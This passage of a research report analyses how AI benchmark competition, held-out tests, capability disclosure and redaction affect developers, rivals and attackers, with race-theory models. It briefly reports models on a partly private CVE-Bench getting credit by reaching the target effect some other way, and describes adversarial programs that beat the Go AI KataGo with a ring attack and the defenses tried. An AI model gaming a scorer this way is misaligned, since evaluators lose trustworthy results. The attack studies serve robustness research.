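5. A is now paying $10 million to defend a lead that it would have anyway, so it stops too. The scores return to 70 and 60, and it pays B to start again.

Whatever the two developers choose, at least one of them would do better by changing its mind. In the language of game theory, there is no Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a developer can overtake the model just above it for less than the higher rank is worth:

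cost of just overtaking < reward for the higher rank − reward for the current rank

The condition is easiest to meet when models have nearly equal scores. That is common on old benchmarks where every leading model does well, and on very hard new ones where they all do badly.

If the race does settle, the developers are ranked in the right order and none of them spends money on raising its score. The proof assumes that a better model needs less extra training to reach a given score, and that this advantage doesn't shrink at higher scores. In a stable outcome, the weakest developer therefore stays last and would waste any money it spent, so it spends nothing. The developer above it then doesn't need to defend its rank and stops spending too, and so on up the ranking.

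The proof covers only developers that each choose a fixed amount of spending, so it doesn't rule out a stable pattern in which they choose their spending at random. It also assumes that scores contain no noise and that developers know how good their rivals' models are. Real developers have to guess, so some may hold back where the theory predicts a race, and others may overspend.

### Training every model before the test

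Chen and colleagues propose tune-before-test, in which the benchmark's designer gives every model the same extra training on the benchmark's kind of task before measuring its score. Extra training helps less and less, so developers then have less to gain from adding their own.

In the example, suppose the designer's training brings A to 85 and B to 78, and each further point now costs $4 million. B would have to spend $32 million on eight more points to win a $20 million prize, so it has no reason to try, and A has no reason to defend its lead.

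The team tested the idea on five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, using size as a stand-in for true quality. The benchmark was Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun in a sentence refers to. With no shared training, 18 extra training steps were enough for one of the models to overtake the next. After 3,000 shared steps, overtaking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps. The larger number is extrapolated from curves fitted to much shorter training runs, so it is only a rough guide.

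The method requires someone to pay to train every model on every benchmark, and the developer of a closed model would have to allow the training. The final score also partly measures how well a model learns from extra training, but most customers use the model without any.

### Held-out test sets

Another option is a held-out test set, whose questions are kept secret. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, analyzes when this works. Chen and colleagues ask whether a leaderboard ranks models correctly, while Truong and colleagues ask whether a test leads developers to neglect useful abilities it doesn't cover.

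In one theoretical model, an evaluator and a developer each know about only some of the tasks that matter to society. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer trains for those and has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator draws tasks at random and keeps them secret until the test, the developer prepares for everything it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of. Secrecy therefore helps only if the developer expects a broad test. If it guesses correctly that the hidden questions resemble last year's, it can train for those.

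The evaluator also has to decide how many tasks to use in each round. A few tasks give a noisy score, but many tasks show the developer what the evaluator tends to ask. Suppose 400 tasks matter and the evaluator runs ten rounds. With 4 tasks a round, the random error in each score is about half as large as the typical spread between tasks, and with 32 it is less than a fifth. But the developer sees 40 tasks in the first case and 320 in the second. In Truong and colleagues' formula, the upper limit on the harm from narrow training grows in proportion to

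tasks seen ÷ (tasks seen + tasks that matter)

This is 9% of its maximum with 4 tasks per round and 44% with 32. The evaluator can undo the damage by adding subjects the test has neglected, for example after users complain about failures it didn't predict. New questions on the same subjects aren't enough. The authors observe that many benchmark developers publish every task and rarely change them, which is the worst possible approach.

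Keeping test questions secret also creates practical problems. OpenAI now favors tasks that experts write privately, but calls the approach "resource-intensive". Outsiders also can't check hidden questions for mistakes. OpenAI's engineers could find hundreds of faulty tasks because the tasks were public, and a secret benchmark with the same faults could mislead readers for years. MLCommons, which keeps its jailbreak prompts secret, deals with this by letting trusted reviewers inspect them.

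The questions may not stay secret from the developer either. An evaluator usually tests a closed model by sending prompts to the developer's servers. Singh and colleagues note that companies that serve their own models can collect every prompt the Arena sends them. A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but the evaluator would have trouble checking whether the developer complied.

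Keeping questions secret also doesn't fix a weak scoring system. CAISI uses a partly private version of CVE-Bench, in which a model has to exploit a known software flaw to produce a certain effect on a server. In 4.8% of the records, models produced the effect in some other way and still got credit, a far higher rate than on the center's two public benchmarks.

### Refreshed questions and independent runs

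An evaluator can instead replace its questions regularly, so that remembered answers soon stop helping. Baack and colleagues point out that this makes a benchmark harder to produce, and that the evaluator has to retest older models to keep scores comparable. A benchmark that ranks 50 models and changes every month needs 600 runs a year. New questions may also repeat earlier ones, as some prompts on the Arena do. They also do little against a developer that trains on the general type of question.

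Independent runs work best against selective reporting. If an outside evaluator tests every released model under the same conditions and publishes all the results, a developer can't choose its best version after seeing the scores or leave out the benchmarks where it did badly. The evaluator can also read the transcripts to see how a model got its answers. Hamin and Edelman recommend this, along with standard rules on what a model may look up during a test. But an independent run doesn't reveal whether the developer trained a model toward the test, because such a model will score well whoever runs it.

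An independent evaluator has to pay for computing time and for staff to review transcripts, and must spend time setting up each new benchmark. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a long-running project that tests many models on common benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. Developers adopt new benchmarks much faster, so buyers will often see a company's own score long before an independent evaluator checks it.

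## How long does a capability advantage last once others study it?

A developer whose model really is better than its rivals' can lose that advantage in two ways. Rivals can imitate the ability, for example through distillation, or opponents can counter it by learning to defeat it without matching it. If a football team has the fastest striker in the league, other teams can imitate it by signing equally fast strikers or counter it by learning to defend deeper.

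To imitate an ability, a developer needs to know that it is possible and roughly how to build it, while an opponent who wants to counter it needs to know where it fails. A high score on a capability evaluation gives the imitator a little of the necessary information and the opponent almost none.

### How opponents beat a superhuman Go program

Some of the best evidence on countering a capability advantage comes from Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones and capture groups they surround. In 2022, KataGo was the strongest Go program that anyone could download, and it played far better than any human.

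In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a Go program. They could run KataGo's neural network on any position but did not use its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. The attacking program repeatedly played fixed copies of KataGo, starting with weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it began to win.

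An attacking program first learned to trick the Go program KataGo into ending games too early. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, after training with 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's training used. The researchers then stopped KataGo from ending games too early, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the corrected KataGo produced a much more robust attack. The new attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, often until one move before the capture.

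KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions per move, it was much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At 10 million positions, which would take a good home computer over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

The attacker was bad at Go, and human amateurs could beat it. It had countered KataGo's strength without coming close to matching it.

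One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would almost guarantee a human professional a win against anyone.

The attack also worked better against other superhuman programs when people played it. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, probably because it had trained only against KataGo, but people who understood the attack beat both.

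KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it to practice and analyze games. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness in those three years of ordinary use, before their project set out to beat KataGo.

After researchers published a weakness in the Go program KataGo, other players copied the ring attack that exploited it, and KataGo's developer began training against the attack. The publication clearly contributed to both, but it included game records and working code. KataGo's playing strength, the closest thing it had to a benchmark score, did not reveal that the program misjudged rings of stones.

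### How far did the defenses help?

In December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training, and it won 47% of its games against the same version when that version examined 4,096 positions per move.

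Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses more thoroughly, each time by training new attackers against the defended program:

- **More practice against known attacks.** KataGo's developer kept adding ring positions to its training. New attackers still beat the best version from the end of 2023, one of them with a trick that had nothing to do with rings. The developer added positions from those attacks too, but another ring attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 positions per move.
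- **Repeated rounds of attack and defense.** The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. A new attacker, which had never faced the intermediate defenders, won 81% of its games against it at 512 positions per move, after using less than 5% as much computing power as the defender.
- **A different kind of neural network.** The researchers built a professional-level Go program on a vision transformer, a different design from KataGo's. It fell to ring attacks as well.

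The defenses helped somewhat. The nine-round defender was harder to beat when it looked further ahead, and attackers won less often against the 2024 KataGo than against the original. But Tseng and colleagues found that a defender could learn to resist one form of the ring attack and still lose to a slight variation, even though the variations were all about equally easy for a human to handle.

These attackers had unusually favorable conditions because they could play a fixed opponent as often as their resources allowed, whereas the provider of a closed AI model can ban suspicious accounts or change the model. But Tseng and colleagues regard Go as favorable for defense too, since the program was far better than any human and an attacker could make only legal moves.

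### Players against OpenAI's Dota 2 bot

In August 2017, OpenAI showed a bot that played one-on-one matches of Dota 2, a video game usually played in teams of five. The bot beat several top professionals, including Sumail, who called it unbeatable after losing six games in a row. In *More on Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI describes what happened when it let people at a tournament try to beat the bot any way they could.

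They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of winning strategy. In one, a player got the game's computer-controlled soldiers to chase him around the map while the bot's tower slowly fell. In another, the player bought items that made him much faster than the bot at the start. The third was a quick series of early attacks, which took a lot of skill to land. OpenAI concluded that the bot could still get confused in situations very different from those it had trained on.

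Some weaknesses were quick to fix. Earlier that week, a professional called Pajkatt had beaten the bot by buying an item early, which the bot had not encountered before. OpenAI added that choice to the bot's training and had a much stronger version by Thursday. The company expected the three newer weaknesses to be similarly easy to fix in one-on-one games, but thought a five-on-five bot would need a general ability to handle strange situations.

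People who played the bot could also copy its play. One of OpenAI's testers, a semi-professional, learned a strategy from the bot and surprised one of the world's best players with it. When OpenAI opened its later five-player system to the public in April 2019, it wrote that it didn't know how far players could exploit the system with clever strategies.

In both games, opponents found the weaknesses by studying the system itself. The bot's victories may have motivated them to try, but they couldn't learn how to win from its win rate. Someone who wants to counter an AI model would similarly learn much more from using it, or from a detailed report of its failures, than from a capability score.

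### When states reveal a secret capability

The developer of a game-playing program usually wants people to see it play, but an army with a secret weapon has to decide whether to reveal it. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019/20), political scientists Green and Long examine this choice for rival states in peacetime.

Adversaries may find ways to weaken a capability once a state reveals it, so most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal such secrets. But a state gets no political benefit from a capability it hides, because adversaries will be "unaware of, and unimpressed by" the true balance of power, as *Conceal or Reveal?* puts it. Green and Long argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if it can be duplicated and if they doubt that the adversary could counter it.

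Suppose a navy can secretly track enemy submarines by their noise. If the enemy could make its submarines quieter within a year, revealing this ability would soon destroy it. If the enemy instead needed a new class of submarine, which might take 15 years, the navy could reveal the ability and use it to impress the enemy for most of that time. Secrecy is also less valuable if the ability can be duplicated, because nobody's advantage then depends on a single secret.

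In *Correspondence*, a published response to the article, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss the risk that a revealed technology will spread through imitation. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* identifies three further reasons to reveal a technology in a crisis: to avoid direct military action, to make a dangerous standoff less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

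AI developers face a similar trade-off, except that their main benefit from revealing an ability is usually commercial, because customers won't pay for an ability they don't know about. Many of the abilities customers pay for are also hard to counter. For example, a rival can't make a customer's software harder for a coding model to repair, so the model's developer has much more to fear from imitation than from countermeasures.

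Cyberattack ability is different because defenders can fix the flaws that a model would exploit. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reported that 21 notable organizations disclosed around 1,500 high or critical software vulnerabilities in June. That was more than 3.5 times the monthly record from before the release of Claude Mythos Preview. Once users patch a flaw, an attacker with a similar model can no longer exploit it.

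Anthropic wanted this to happen and lost nothing by it, because it didn't plan to attack anyone. A government that hoped to use such a model against its adversaries would see the same patches as a loss. The rise also doesn't show how much effect publishing the scores had, because some of the organizations fixing software could use the model.

### How quickly do rivals catch up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number. GPT-4 ranked first on it for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI, and no model has led for as long since. OpenAI's o1 came closest, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since early 2024 and that a model typically kept it for about seven weeks.

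Seven weeks is a poor estimate of how long a developer's advantage lasts, for two reasons. A developer can replace its own leading model, which ends the older model's time in first place without helping any rival. A rival can also catch up without taking first place. GPT-5.5 Pro, released on April 23, 2026, scored 161.3 in Epoch's summer table, and Claude Fable 5, released 47 days later, scored 161.0. Each score had a margin of error of several points, so OpenAI's lead had effectively disappeared even though its model still ranked first.

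Open-weight models are further behind. Epoch AI measures their lag by checking how long ago the best closed models reached the same score on the index. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026. In October 2025, it had estimated the lag at three months, or about 7 points.

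The lag depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a visual test of assembling IKEA furniture. It also reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Someone running a model at home may therefore have to wait considerably longer than someone renting powerful computers.

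The true lag may also be longer than these scores suggest if open-weight developers train more heavily for the benchmarks.

### The lag on cyber tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in cyber abilities. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

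The two ends of the range come from different tests. On 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or taking a program apart, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also put models in simulated company networks, where they had to carry out an entire attack alone. The main attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer network tests.

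The open models were also cheaper. One long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that it couldn't predict from these results whether open models would repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

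Other evidence suggests the gap is wider at the top. A US government assessment by CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at release but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and AISI then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder reported that it outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks and couldn't complete the hardest stages of exploit development.

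In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3, by then the best open-weight model on its cyber index, was six to seven months behind. Epoch's figure is newer than AISI's but comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has grown since July.

The ability to turn published security fixes into working attacks seems to have spread on a similar schedule. In April, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could do this with some fixes for under $2,000. On October 29, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had done it with fixes for six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. The two tests used different software, so GLM-5.3 may still be worse at this than Mythos Preview was. But defenders had less than seven months between Anthropic's announcement and evidence that a downloadable model could do something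 similar.

None of these measurements isolates the effect of disclosure. A lag of four months reflects everything that helps rivals catch up, including their own research, published papers, staff who change jobs, and distillation. Disclosure might have shortened the lag by a few weeks or not at all.

### A simple model of the advantage

A simple model can show when disclosure would matter most. Suppose that an advantage ends as soon as rivals match it or opponents learn to counter it. If each has a constant chance of happening from one day to the next, then

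expected duration = 1 / (imitation rate + countering rate)

Each rate is 1 divided by the average time that process would take alone. If rivals need 4 months on average to match an ability and opponents need 12 to counter it, the advantage lasts

1 / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3 months

This is less than four months because opponents sometimes get there before rivals do. Now suppose that disclosure halves the average time to counter the ability, from 12 months to 6:

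1 / (1/4 + 1/6) = 2.4 months

Secrecy therefore buys 0.6 months, or about 18 days. It buys so little because rivals will usually match the ability before anyone counters it, whether or not the developer publishes. The table shows how this changes with other numbers:

| Average time to match | Average time to counter | Duration if secret | Duration if disclosed | Gain from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
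| 4 months | 12 months, or 6 if disclosed | 3.0 months | 2.4 months | 0.6 months |
| 24 months | 12 months, or 6 if disclosed | 8.0 months | 4.8 months | 3.2 months |
| 4 months, or 2 if disclosed | 12 months | 3.0 months | 1.7 months | 1.3 months |
| 4 months, or 2 if disclosed | 12 months, or 6 if disclosed | 3.0 months | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |

Secrecy helps more if rivals are slow to match the ability, as in the second row, or if disclosure speeds up whatever would probably have ended the advantage anyway. In the third row, disclosure halves the time to match the ability instead of the time to counter it, and secrecy extends the advantage by about twice as much as in the first row.

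The model also gives a rough version of Green and Long's trade-off. If publishing shortens an advantage from 3 months to 2.4, the developer still gains as long as publishing raises what the advantage earns each month by more than 25%. In the second row, the increase would have to exceed 67%. Publishing would easily raise earnings that much for a developer that can't attract customers without published scores, but it might not for a military that can use a capability in secret.

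These numbers are illustrative. The four-month figure is close to Epoch's figure for the lag of open-weight models, but closed rivals may catch up faster. Nobody has measured the 12-month figure or how disclosure affects either one.

The assumption of a constant chance is also unrealistic. If rivals take four months on average to match the ability, it implies a 22% chance that a rival will do so within the first month. That is too high if the rival has to train a new model from scratch and too low if it already has one nearly ready. If rivals always needed exactly four months, the advantage would last four months whether opponents took 12 months to counter it or six, so disclosure in the first row would not shorten it.

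In the model, an advantage also ends completely and permanently, but KataGo's did not. Its developer repeatedly made it resistant to known attacks, and researchers then found new ones. Even at its most vulnerable, KataGo kept nearly all of its advantage against opponents who had never heard of the ring attack.

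## What does a withheld result tell rivals?

A developer can withhold a result to prolong an advantage or keep a dangerous finding from attackers. This works only if readers learn little from the omission. A rival who knows that the developer usually publishes its biology scores will wonder why the latest system card leaves them out, and may guess correctly.

### Why silence can reveal a result

Two economists showed in 1981 that, under certain conditions, staying silent reveals as much as publishing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines someone selling closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller can give the exact number, make a vague but true claim or say nothing, but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six apples", customers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have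 promised seven and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they conclude the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to give the exact number.

The same reasoning applies to benchmark scores. Suppose developers' scores on a coding test are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and customers at first assume that a developer that publishes nothing scored 50, the average.

1. Every developer that scored above 50 publishes, because customers would otherwise underrate its model.
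2. Customers notice that only developers below 50 are still silent, so they now assume that a silent developer scored about 25.
3. Developers between 25 and 50 now publish too, and the assumption falls to 12.5.
4. This continues until only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

Economists call this unravelling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything the salesman leaves out is unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Rivals can infer the same things from a developer's silence as its customers do.

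The argument holds only if readers know that the result exists, publishing it costs almost nothing, and readers can check what the developer claims.

### Where the argument fails for AI evaluations

Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can tell when the salesman is hiding something. Readers of a system card often can't, because the developer may never have run the test. Suppose only half of the developers in the coding example ran it. Customers can't assume the worst about a silent developer, since it may have no score. Unravelling then stops at a score of about 41, and developers with lower scores can hide among those that have none. If 80% had run the test, unravelling would stop at about 31. A developer that promises to run the same tests on every model therefore makes its later silences more informative.

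Publishing also has downsides for the developer. If it does as much harm as scoring ten points lower on the test would, unravelling stops at a score of 20. For dangerous abilities, the harm probably rises with the score, because a strong result is more likely to help attackers or alarm regulators. A cautious developer may therefore publish its weak results and withhold its strong ones, which is the opposite of what a seller of apples would do. Readers should suspect that a model with no coding score is poor at coding, but if the bioweapons score is missing, they might suspect that the model is dangerously good. Cyber ability is both a danger and a selling point, so a missing cyber score could mean either a strong result or a weak one.

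A rival can sometimes narrow this down by asking what the developer would have gained from publishing. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons that firms in patent races reveal progress, such as showing strength or persuading cautious competitors to quit. A company that stops advertising its lead may have lost it.

The third difficulty is checking claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can check, with a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy". Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark on a public model, but they usually can't check a score for a restricted model or for a version without safeguards. If weak developers can safely exaggerate, readers will discount every claim, and a developer that stays silent will look little worse than one that claims a strong result.

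Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to hear only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the least favorable of these. By this logic, if a launch announcement highlights five benchmarks, readers should assume the model did no better on the others than on the least impressive of the five.

### When redaction depends on the result

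Suppose a developer redacts 90% of results above a danger threshold and 10% of results below it. A reader knows these rates and initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed the threshold. Then the system card comes out with the result redacted.

Out of 100 such models, 20 would have crossed the threshold, and the developer would redact 18 of their results. It would also redact 8 of the other 80. So 18 of the 26 redacted results would be above the threshold:

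P(crossed, given redaction) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 69%

The redaction has more than tripled the reader's estimate, though the reader still doesn't know the score or how the testers obtained it. A rival deciding whether to pursue an ability, or a thief deciding whose model to steal, may not need those details.

A reader's estimate after seeing a redaction depends on what they believed beforehand. An initial estimate of 5% rises to only 32%, while one of 50% rises to 90%. Readers rarely know the true redaction rates, but they can sometimes estimate them from a developer's policy and past reports, especially if the policy ties disclosure to the result, as the Frontier Model Forum's tiers do. A redaction adds little if the developer has already announced that it is applying its strictest safeguards, because readers will have drawn their conclusions from that announcement.

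### Redacting regardless of the result

The developer can remove the signal by redacting safe results as often as dangerous ones. This table keeps the 90% rate for results above the threshold and varies the rate for those below it:

| Share of results below the threshold that the developer redacts | Reader's estimate after a redaction | Results below the threshold that the public sees, out of 80 |
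|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 72 |
| 30% | 43% | 56 |
| 50% | 31% | 40 |
| 90% | 20% | 8 |

In the last row, a redaction leaves the reader's estimate at 20%, where it started. But the public loses 64 results that would have shown a model was below the threshold. Customers have less to compare, and outsiders have less to cite when they think a developer has misjudged a risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder to debate the risks in public.

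A narrower rule withholds less information. For example, MLCommons plans to publish only averages for indiscriminate weapons, so it can publish more about other subjects. Because the rule covers every system, nobody can infer anything about one of them from its missing score.

Such a rule is hard to keep when the result is good. A developer whose model turns out to be harmless will be tempted to publish that result to reassure customers. If it makes an exception, readers will have reason to worry the next time it withholds a result.

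A developer could also publish only whether the model crossed the threshold. If readers could mostly have worked this out from a redaction, stating it reveals little and keeps them from suspecting harmless models.

### Does knowing more about rivals make a race safer?

So far, the question has been how much rivals learn from silence. It also matters what they do with the knowledge. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a race in which teams that know more about one another often take greater risks. They make these assumptions:

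- Several teams are racing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each a capability between 0 and some maximum.
- Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score always wins.
- The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. Otherwise there is a disaster.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the enmity between the teams, so at an enmity of 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

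Suppose there are two teams, the leader is 0.3 ahead, enmity is 0.5, and both know all this. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the other team to overtake it, so it chooses

safety = lead / enmity = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety below 0.3, which would also bring its expected payoff below 0.3. It gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 by letting the leader win, so it doesn't try. The chance of disaster is 40%. If the lead were only 0.1, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%. Public information is therefore most dangerous when the teams are close.

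If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the greatest risks. But a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes rare as capability matters more. These are the chances of disaster for two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas:

| Enmity | Maximum capability | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
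|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The last row is an exception. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than capability, public information can be safer than private information. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

### When luck matters

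In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. They keep the trade-off between safety and performance but give the state that is behind some chance of winning:

probability that state 1 wins = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−m × lead</sup>)

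Here *lead* is state 1's advantage in performance, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), and m is the race's "decisiveness". If the lead is 0.5, state 1 wins 73% of the time when m is 2 and over 99% of the time when m is 10.

In both papers, more enmity means more danger, and a race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. AI developers can hardly avoid learning about their own models, so the useful comparison is between private and public information. Their findings partly differ on which is safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer unless the race is highly decisive.

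They attribute this to two opposing effects of public information. Rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, while rivals who learn they are close cut corners to win. If luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, and the first effect is larger. In the example they plot, public information becomes the more dangerous kind when m is above about 6. At that level, a rival with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

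Whether AI development is that decisive is a matter of judgment. The top spot on Epoch AI's index changes hands often, which suggests that small leads are not very decisive. But both papers are about a single large prize, and someone who expects the first superintelligence to settle the competition would think the race very decisive.

Both papers also compare knowing a rival's exact capability with not knowing it at all. A single published score or redaction makes a much smaller difference to what a rival knows.

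### Secrecy can make rivals overestimate a lead

A rival may wrongly take a redaction as proof of a dangerous ability. In the earlier example, 8 of the 26 redacted results were below the threshold, so a rival that assumed this about all of them would be wrong almost a third of the time and might rush to match an ability that didn't exist.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar mistake in the Cold War. In 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The Americans couldn't check this, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a rapid buildup. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Fear of a German atomic bomb had also driven the American bomb project.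 Albert Einstein later wrote that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

Openness has also started races. The Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own program. South Africa, however, built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues use these cases to illustrate their model, but they differ in too many other ways to test it.

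Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could progress faster by choosing an unsafe option, and they chose it more often when they had fallen behind. This finding came from exploratory analysis, and the comparison the researchers had planned in advance showed no clear effect. If companies behave the same way, a rival that overestimates a competitor's lead may cut corners.

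A rival that correctly learns it is far behind might also take more risks, which would weaken the idea that a visible gap calms a race. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) suggests that the effect of a gap depends on how hostile the rivals are. In the paper's model, a moderately hostile state that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, but between bitter enemies a larger gap makes the race more dangerous.

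### Openness can help rivals slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), economists Fudenberg and Koh give a different reason for openness. In their model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. If either firm gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that ends their profits. They can agree to move only as fast as safety research does, but each will be tempted to race ahead in secret.

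Suppose rival firms agree to pursue safety research, which advances at half the speed of all-out development, and each firm can hide its progress for six months. A firm that breaks the agreement can gain the equivalent of three months of all-out development before its rival notices. The longer firms can hide their progress, the more they gain by cheating, and beyond a certain delay the agreement collapses. Firms can therefore benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to an embedded evaluator.

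What the firms can see of each other matters only at intermediate levels of risk. If the risk is low, they race regardless, and if it is high enough, they hold back even without watching each other. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, finds that when firms can't reliably tell whether a rival has stopped, a dangerous race can become a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up first.

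In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose a safety level once and can't react afterward, so information about a rival's capability can tempt a team to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other and can punish cheating, so the same information can make an agreement enforceable. This difference is the main reason Armstrong and colleagues are more pessimistic about the effects of such information.

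An agreement of this kind doesn't require publishing dangerous details, since each firm needs to know only how far its rival has got. Governments have a similar arrangement in the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another's territory to reduce uncertainty. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) mention the treaty in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They warn that working together on tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities could leak sensitive information, and think that verification methods may be a safer subject for cooperation.

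### Attackers and defenders

Attackers are a different problem from rivals because a developer can't hope for an agreement with attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its largest GPT-2 language models in 2019. Critics of the delay used arguments from computer security, such as that attackers would build the technology anyway and that defenders need to study it.

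Shevlane and Dafoe think these arguments work better for software flaws, which programmers can often fix within weeks and update over the internet. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. The paper tentatively concludes that publication does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases. It leaves out other benefits of openness, such as economic growth and accountability.

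Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers most when they couldn't have discovered the knowledge themselves but can use it, which they call the "Goldilocks zone". Defenders benefit most if publication alerts them to something new and an effective fix exists that is easy to spread.

These factors apply to results as well as methods, but often lead to different conclusions. An attacker may need little more than published code or model weights, but can do almost nothing with a capability score. A surprising score probably most helps well-funded developers that could build a similar model once they knew it was possible. Using a safeguard score takes much less skill, but attackers can often get the same information by testing the model themselves.

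The case for publishing is usually stronger for cyber results than for biology results, at least if defenders have time to act. Defenders can respond to a cyber result by patching faster, but a biology result may be less useful to them because some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against.

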